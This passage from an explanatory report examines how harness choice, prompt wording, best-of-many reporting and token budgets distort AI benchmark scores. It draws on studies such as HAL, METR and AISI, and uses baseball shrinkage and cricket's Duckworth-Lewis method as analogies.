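*Agent Evaluation Reliability* also estimates how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. Estimated agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses.

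The high reliability on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, is also doubtful because every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and log-odds magnify small differences between scores this low.

Low reliability can result from the choice of models as well as from the benchmark. If the models were closer in ability, so that M fell from 1 to 0.25 while I stayed at 0.5, the ceiling with one harness would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. A benchmark that can separate models from several generations may therefore fail to separate this year's leading ones.

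Combining benchmarks can also reduce the noise. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of task, the study projects that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The study also compared its ranking, adjusted to remove harness effects, with four outside benchmarks. The adjusted ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with them, compared with 0.46 for HAL's average scores. However, three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was statistically conclusive on its own.

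### Large differences between harnesses

GAIA, the general-assistant test, is one of the benchmarks on which HAL ranks models least reliably. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, reached a similar result with a simpler method. It compared the order of HAL's models in GAIA's two harnesses and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.17, which means that about 58% of model pairs kept their order when the harness changed. HAL has only about a dozen models in both harnesses, which would give the correlation a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the true agreement could be anything from none to moderate.

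The two analyses seem to conflict on CORE-Bench Hard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports agreement of 0.852 between harnesses, based on 34 models and three harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between models' ranks in CORE-Agent and in Claude Code, but the Claude Code results they describe are for Claude models, a small and closely related group whose order can easily change. Neither result predicts how a new model will behave, as GPT-5.4's poor score in CORE-Agent on the corrected tasks shows.

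A controlled experiment gives better evidence about GAIA. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the hypotheses, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. In ReAct, the simplest harness, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before it starts.

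On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two, because counting them penalizes the harness for the provider's fault, while excluding them may remove harder questions that required more searching.

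ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Part of the gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how each harness organises the work.

The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is stronger than the evidence for any particular gap. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all five models equally, whether or not the faulty attempts were counted. GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions varied by only 6 points across the harnesses.

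Starace had predicted that harnesses would matter less to more capable models. With the faulty attempts left out, the easier questions fit this prediction within the Claude family:

| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The most capable model had the largest gap on the harder questions. Yao and colleagues, however, found that the higher-scoring of their ten models tended to vary less between harnesses. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the problem will shrink as models improve.

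The gap between a model's best and worst harness can exaggerate how much the harness matters. In Yao and colleagues' results, that gap was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. But if seven harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by 5.4 points on average by chance. They also tested whether choosing a harness for each model helps, making the choices on some of the tasks and checking them on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by less than 0.15 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

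The tenth model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. In the logs the researchers inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly always to read a file. It never made this mistake in OpenCode, and other models in Goose read text files through the command line. Qwen's mistaken calls affected only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected, so they can't account for the 39-point gap. The researchers also found that Qwen often made the right decisions in Goose but failed to turn them into finished files.

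### Small differences in score, large differences in cost

Some studies have found that the harness hardly affects scores. METR tested whether model developers' own harnesses would increase its estimates of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before taking one.

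METR then resampled its results many times to compare the harnesses. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe.

METR considered whether its tests had handicapped the makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. It was concerned that Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code when its budget of 8 million tokens ran out, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result. A more likely handicap is that both harnesses are designed to work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR also thought that small changes to its versions of the two harnesses might moderately improve their results.

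Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If that holds up, which of METR's own two harnesses works better depends on the model, and METR compared each maker's product with the better harness for that model, which is a demanding test.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

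The number of tokens used per solved task differed between systems by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing with both models. In OpenCode, for example, the models tended to idle until time ran out. These findings suggest that the harness affected how the models worked much more than how often they succeeded.

In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, a specialised harness matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to two years of progress. But some specialised harnesses improved accuracy only by using many more tokens.

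A model can cost more to run in one harness than in another and still complete fewer tasks. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 95 cents per task in the Nanobot harness and 32 cents in OpenClaw, but it fully completed 25% of tasks with Nanobot and 31% with OpenClaw.

### Why the studies disagree

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, repeating every combination three times. Harnesses and the interaction between model and harness together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average scores. The rest came from differences between models and between repeat runs.

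The studies that ran new tests differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Effect of harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 3 | 4, three per model | 39, scientific code | 8 to 44 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274, general work | 5 to 39 points |
| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139, general questions | 3 to 28 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 107, medical | About a quarter of variation, with interaction |
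| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50, command-line | 0 to 8 points |
| METR | 2 | 4, two per model | Time-horizon suite | Not significant |

Each point range is the gap between one model's scores under different harnesses, but the ranges aren't directly comparable across studies. A study with seven harnesses is more likely than a study with two to include one that works poorly with the model, and small task sets produce larger gaps by chance.

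The choice of harnesses explains part of the disagreement. METR compared mature, general-purpose harnesses that give a model broadly similar abilities. HAL usually compares a general-purpose harness with one designed for the benchmark, and Starace's harnesses differed in their tools. The largest gap in the table came from CORE-Agent, in which GPT-5.4 often gave up on the original code. Without CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4's gap would have been about 10 points instead of 44.

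The choice of models also matters. Goose and OpenCode, which appear in two of the studies, were 39 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B but no more than 8 points apart for Qwen 3.6 Plus, though the tasks differed. Goose was the best of the seven harnesses for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the 39-point gap doesn't show that it is weak in general. A few severe mismatches, such as a model that keeps calling a missing tool, can produce most of the interaction between model and harness in a study, so whether a study finds a large effect can depend on whether it includes one of them.

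The measured effect of a harness depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemma4-26B answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in Codex. On clinical data workflows, it scored only 1% in both because the tasks were too hard for it. Across the study, harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were, so short tasks that almost every system finishes would show less difference.

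An average score can also hide changes in which tasks a system solves. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode on CORE-Bench v1.1, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found the same pattern in HAL, estimating an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model.

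These studies don't support a single figure for how much harnesses matter. For two strong models in mature, general-purpose harnesses, it's reasonable to expect a difference of a few points. That estimate is a poor basis for correcting a particular score, because an occasional mismatch between model and harness can lower a score by 40 points, and the only way to detect one is to test that model in that harness.

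### Models trained in their maker's harness

A company that makes both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could use reinforcement learning to train Claude in Claude Code while also adapting Claude Code to Claude, and that outside developers would struggle to match the result because they can't afford to train a leading model around their own software. Their evidence is that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but this could also happen if Claude Code were simply a good harness.

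If joint training has a large effect, a model should gain more from its maker's harness than other companies' models do. Yao and colleagues ran three OpenAI models and several from other companies in Codex, so their scores allow a rough check. The figures below compare each group's average score in Codex with its average in the other six harnesses:

| Tasks | OpenAI's models in Codex | Other companies' models in Codex |
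| --- | --- | --- |
| 274 general tasks | 0.7 points lower | 2.3 points higher |
| 26 tasks with images or other media | 8.8 points higher | 11.1 points lower |

On the general tasks, OpenAI's three models gained no more from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than other companies' models did, and none of the three had its highest score there. Most of the other models' gain from Codex came from Qwen3.8-27B, which did very badly in Goose and Nanobot. On the multimodal tasks, OpenAI's models gained about 20 points more from Codex than the others did, and two of the three had their highest scores there. But there were only 26 multimodal tasks, each combination ran once, and Kimi-K3's very low score in Codex accounts for much of the difference.

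Other results are also mixed. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 did best in their makers' harnesses, but Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent. METR found no significant advantage for either maker's harness. It said OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex might be much better suited to Codex than the standard GPT-5 it tested, but doubted the difference would more than double the time horizon. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, on which proprietary models performed best in their makers' software.

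Even if models consistently did better in their makers' harnesses, that wouldn't prove that training caused the advantage. METR describes Claude Code and Codex as explicitly optimised for their makers' models, and engineers can do that by rewriting prompts and tools without changing the model. A harness might also pass images to a rival's model in a format that the model handles badly. To isolate the effect of training, a developer could train copies of one version of a model in different harnesses for the same amount of time, then test every copy in every harness, but outsiders can't do this with closed models.

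A language model can't carry out a long task without software to run its actions, so its ability at such tasks is undefined without a harness. Models can be ranked by their average score over a stated set of harnesses, but the weight given to each harness can determine the ranking, as it did for the leading models on ARC-AGI-3.

A customer who will use a model only in its maker's harness should judge it only by its results there. A developer building new software around the model should give those results little or no weight, because skills the model learned in one harness may not carry over to another.

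## Prompts and unequal tuning effort

Every harness contains a prompt, which can often be worded in several equally reasonable ways, so the evaluator's choice adds noise to the score. A laboratory announcing a new model may also try dozens of prompts and publish the best result, which biases the score upwards. Evaluators can reduce the noise by averaging over several prompts. To correct the bias, they need to know which prompts the laboratory tried, or retest the chosen prompt on new tasks.

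### Treating the prompt as a random draw

Early measurements suggested that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as colons, capital letters and line breaks. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, switching to a different layout gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time.

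In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so no single correction for that wording could work for both models.

An evaluator can treat the prompt as a random draw from all reasonable prompts, test several, and report the average and spread of the scores. Some of that spread is sampling error, which should be subtracted first. If the scores from ten prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each score has an independent standard error of 3, differences between prompts account for a standard deviation of about √(5² − 3²) = 4 points. A score from a single prompt could then be 8 points from the average over all prompts, however many tasks the model attempts.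 Averaging over ten prompts reduces the standard error from wording to about 4/√10 = 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points each way.

When comparing two models, the evaluator should run both on the same prompts and calculate one model's lead over the other for each prompt. The spread of those leads shows how much the ranking depends on wording.

Running a hundred prompts on every question costs a hundred times as much as running one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, avoid most of that cost with a method called PromptEval. It gives each prompt a small, balanced share of the questions and fits the equation

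log-odds of a correct answer = prompt − question difficulty

Different prompts share some questions, so the fit can distinguish a good prompt from an easy set of questions, much as testing the same models under different harnesses makes the harnesses comparable. For each prompt, PromptEval combines the answers it has with predictions for the questions it skipped. On MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompts with about as much compute as two ordinary runs. The middle of the spread takes few answers to estimate, but the scores of the best and worst prompts take more.

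Polo and colleagues also found that averaging over subjects hides a lot of the variation between prompts. Within a single MMLU subject, most of the 15 open models they tested had a gap of around 10 points between their best and worst prompts. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first whichever prompt they used.

### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

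Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording in early studies came from the grading methods. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the grader compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues' main results relied on a similar comparison of probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact text matches on many tasks, so both studies probably overstate how much wording affected what the models could do.

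A model's average score can stay stable across prompts while its individual answers change. In a human check of 50 GPQA Diamond questions, Gemma-2 was either always right or always wrong across the twelve templates on only 52%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording a question can correct a wrong answer as well as make a right one wrong, so the changes partly cancel out.

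Prompts affect scores more when they change how the model approaches a task. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks. The average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt and 66.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Automatic optimisers, which searched for better instructions and examples, averaged only 66.3%.

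The reasoning prompt especially helped models that didn't already reason by default. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with the standard prompt, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 Mini scored 34.0%. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%. This source of unfairness should be smaller now that leading models usually reason by default.

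Evidence from 2026 is thinner and covers unusual tasks. *PersistBench* (2026), which measures how often models misuse stored memories, reworded 50 of its test cases. On one type of failure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%. The larger change is a net difference of only four cases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge robots' progress and found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

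When a strong model answers questions and the grader is good, it is reasonable to allow a few points for differences in prompt wording, which is consistent with Epoch AI's inconclusive GPQA Diamond runs. That allowance may be too small if a language model does the grading, because the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the results. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts, and the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

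### The bias from reporting the best prompt

Suppose a laboratory tries ten equally good prompts and measures each with an independent standard error of 3 points, which takes about 270 tasks per prompt. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. The best result will therefore be about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points too high. The bias grows with the number of prompts, though more and more slowly:

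| Equally good prompts tried | Average bias in the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

If a rival model is just as good but is tested with only one prompt, the laboratory's model will appear to lead by 4.6 points on average. The bias is smaller when all ten prompts run on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score together. If the prompts' scores share three quarters of their error variance, the bias halves to 2.3 points.

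In practice, some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's advantage is real. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this effect on a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings.

### Shrinking the winner's score

A well-known example of separating luck from ability comes from baseball. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They moved each player's early average most of the way towards the group's average of .265, rather than assuming he would carry on as he started.

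To decide how far, they converted the averages to a scale on which luck alone has a standard deviation of 1, then added up the squared deviations from the group's mean. If all 18 players had been equally good, the total, V, would have been around 17. It was about 19, so luck could explain nearly all the differences. The share of each deviation to keep is

share kept = 1 − (number of players − 3)/V = 1 − 15/19 = 0.21

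Four of the players show how this worked:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Jay Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him because his earlier seasons showed that he was an unusually good hitter, which the formula did not take into account. A version of the formula that limits how far any estimate can move put him at .334, much closer to his actual .346.

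The same formula works for prompts if the laboratory publishes all their scores. Suppose ten prompts average 60%, the best scores 67%, and each has an independent standard error of 3 points. If the squared deviations from 60% add up to 144, the share to keep is

1 − (10 − 3) × 3²/144 = 0.56

The best prompt's estimated score is then 60 + 0.56 × 7 = 63.9%, so about 3 points of its 7-point advantage were probably luck. If the prompts were equally good, the squared deviations would add up to about 81, and the formula would keep only 22% of the advantage. The formula can also shrink the score too far, as it did with Clemente, if the best prompt has a real advantage, such as a worked example that the other nine lack.

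### Testing the winner on fresh tasks

A simpler remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another. The luck that helped it score highest on the first set doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new tasks is its true average. This holds however many prompts the laboratory tried, and whether or not their quality follows a bell curve. The new tasks must be of the same kind as the old ones, and the laboratory must use them only once, because the bias returns if it tests five finalists on them and reports the best.

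*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared the two remedies on programs that repeatedly generate candidates and keep those that score well. When programs measured their own improvement on the same tasks they had used for selection, they overstated the gain by an average of 10.8 points with 16 tasks, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but with 16 tasks its estimates for particular setups still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

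Holding back tasks leaves fewer for choosing the prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, which splits the tasks many times, weights the prompts using one part, scores them on the other, and averages the results. In tests on eleven open models, using SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. However, SIREN usually weights the prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 67% gets only 7% more weight than one that scores 60%, so the result is close to an average over the shortlisted prompts and may understate how well the best one can do.

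### Evidence of selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers, then converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants and published only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

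The size of the resulting bias is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice but gave inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena's leaderboard.

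Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. The gap is therefore unremarkable, but selecting the best of several variants can still inflate a rating. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants tested this briefly would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average. This is more than Arena's estimate, which assumes more votes, but far less than 100 points.

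Arena is right that new votes reduce the bias, because they act as a fresh test set. But if the earlier votes stay in the rating, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes is only halved by 3,000 more. Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the rating "provisional" until it had another 2,000 votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted companies to publish every score, which would also let outsiders apply shrinkage.

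A leaderboard's top score is biased upward even if no results are hidden, because the top model is partly the luckiest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks, ranking the models again, and measuring how far each winner exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, they lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%, a correction larger than 7 of the 13 improvements in the top score during 2025. They also checked the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half the tasks and testing it on the other half, and it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method corrects only for selection among the entries on the leaderboard, not for selection among private variants.

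Epoch AI found little sign of inflated scores on GPQA Diamond when it compared developers' figures with its own:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |

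None of these differences is statistically significant, nor is the difference for an eighth model, Mistral Large, whose published score came from a third party. But the standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the test would usually miss a 2-point inflation in any one score. Six of the seven developers' figures are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1. This is good evidence against a typical inflation of 4 or 5 points on this benchmark, but not against one of 1 or 2 points.

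The comparison includes only one model from each developer, so it leaves out the 10-point discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers also have less to tune on GPQA Diamond than they would on an agent benchmark.

### Effort that nobody recorded

If a laboratory publishes a score of 67% and doesn't say how many prompts it tried, outsiders can't calculate the bias. With a standard error of 3 points, the correction could be zero if it tried one prompt or 7.5 points if it tried a hundred equally good ones. Even the laboratory may not know the number, because engineers often adjust prompts informally over several months without keeping every result. If the model is still available, someone can get an unbiased score for the published prompt by testing it on fresh tasks, but that doesn't show how much effort went into finding the prompt or how a rival model would have scored with the same effort.

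A model may also score too low because nobody has looked for a good prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimiser to tune the instructions separately for five models from 2024. Over eight datasets, only about 62% of model pairs kept their order after tuning (an average Kendall's tau of 0.23). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an open model with only 8 billion parameters moved into first place. The study is small, and the researchers didn't repeat the optimisation to see how much the results varied.

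No formula can estimate how much a model's score would rise if someone tuned its prompt. Gains for other models are a poor guide, since Aali and colleagues' best prompts added 2.3 points for o3 Mini and 12.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. In a new comparison, evaluators can give every model the same prompt optimiser and number of trials, then score the chosen prompts on tasks not used in tuning. This equalises the effort, although the optimiser may still work better with some models.

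## Unequal inference compute

A model can also score higher because it had more inference compute, which is the computing a model uses while it answers rather than during training. Evaluators usually limit inference compute with a token budget, and the budgets vary. One laboratory may let its model use 30 million tokens on a task for which a leaderboard's limit is one million.

### How cricket adjusts a shortened innings

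In a one-day cricket match, each side bats once, for up to 50 overs of six balls each. Its innings ends early if ten of its batters are out, which is called losing ten wickets. The side batting second has to beat the first side's total. If rain takes away some of its overs, officials have to lower the target. Lowering it in proportion to the overs would make it too easy, because a side with 25 overs and all its wickets can take more risks than one whose wickets have to last for 50, so it usually scores more than half the runs it would score in 50.

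Duckworth and Lewis (1998), in *A fair method for resetting the target in interrupted one-day cricket matches*, treated overs and wickets as a single combined resource. Their formula for the average number of runs a side will still score, with u overs left and w wickets lost, is

Z(u, w) = Z₀(w) × (1 − e^(−b(w) × u))

Z₀(w) is the number of runs the side would add on average if the overs never ran out, and b(w) sets how quickly further overs stop helping. Dividing Z(u, w) by Z(50, 0), the average for a full innings, gives the percentage of resources the side has left. Duckworth and Lewis's 2002 table, *The D/L (Duckworth/Lewis) method of adjusting target scores*, lists every combination. These are a few of them:

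| Overs left | No wickets lost | 2 lost | 5 lost | 9 lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100.0% | 85.1% | 49.0% | 4.7% |
| 40 | 89.3% | 77.8% | 47.6% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 75.1% | 67.3% | 44.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 56.6% | 52.4% | 38.6% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 30.8% | 26.1% | 4.7% |

Suppose the first side makes 250 runs from its full resources, and rain leaves the second side with 80% of its own. The second side would tie with 250 × 80/100 = 200 runs, so it needs 201 to win. A side that starts with 33 overs instead of 50 has about that share of its resources (79.8%). Scaling by overs alone would set its target at only 166.

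The table also covers rain in the middle of an innings. If a side has lost two wickets and has 30 overs left when rain stops play, and 20 overs left when play resumes, it has lost 67.3 − 52.4 = 14.9% of its resources.

The method assumes that one resource curve fits every side. A strong side scores more runs than a weak one from the same resources, but the formula assumes both score the same fraction of their runs by each stage. Jewson and French (2018), in *A comment on the Duckworth-Lewis-Stern method*, explain that teams making large totals score a larger share of their runs early than the original formula predicted. A later edition therefore straightened the curve for high targets. The current Duckworth-Lewis-Stern method, which replaced that edition in October 2014 according to the ICC's *The D/L methodology* (2016), also varies the amount of straightening with the overs left. The curve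 still doesn't depend on which team is batting.

### Testing the single curve on AI models

A capability curve shows how a model's success rate changes with the compute it may use. If every model's curve had the same shape, evaluators could use a few anchor models to build a table for converting any score to any budget, like the one cricket uses to adjust targets in shortened matches. For example, the better of two models might score 1.2 times as much as the other at every budget. It would gain more points from extra tokens, but both curves would flatten at the same budget and never cross.

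The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured enough of these curves to test the idea in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. All six models used the same simple harness, which summarised earlier work when the history passed 130,000 tokens. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In half the attempts, it received feedback on whether its answers were correct.

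The token limits were between 5 and 30 million per run. The table compares them with the budgets that other evaluators typically use, taking the top of the range where there is one. The last column divides the average gain by the size of the budget increase, measured in tenfold steps:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | AISI's limit | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
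| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. On HealthBench Hard, which consists of difficult medical conversations, using 625 times as many tokens barely raised scores. Terminal-Bench scores also appear to gain little, but only because the budget grew by just over a third. Relative to the increase in budget, they rose nearly as steeply as FrontierMath scores.

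Different starting budgets also explain an apparent contradiction between AISI's publications. McFadyen and colleagues found little headroom on the two software benchmarks, while AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger budgets raised performance on them by about 25%. That gain is measured from a budget of one million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues measured from the most generous budgets in common use. For Terminal-Bench, they started from the 3.3 hours allowed for its longest tasks, although the median task has a limit of 15 minutes.

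These results rule out one curve for all benchmarks. If all models had the same curve on any given benchmark, an evaluator could still use a separate table for each benchmark, as cricket uses different curves for high and low targets.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By that rule, all six models had flattened on HealthBench Hard by 16,000 tokens but were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than most of the newer ones. This is only weak evidence against a shared curve, because the study used twelve FrontierMath problems with five runs at each, so one late success would be enough to make a flat curve count as rising.

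Cybersecurity tasks provide stronger evidence. The study includes AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and the size of the gain.

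The same correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. With only six values, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in seven. The correlation was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two benchmarks. The claim that newer models benefit more from compute is therefore well supported for AISI's cyber tasks, plausible for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and unsupported for the remaining three benchmarks.

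A steeper curve in points could still fit cricket's assumption, since a better side gains more runs from the same overs. But the newer models also solve different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less to using fewer tokens.

Harder tasks tend to need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb, which goes from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's, implies a steeper rise. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which greatly lowers a model's score on them, but only if the model could have solved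 them with more tokens.

### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI measures cyber ability with time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would be comparable over time. From these results, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

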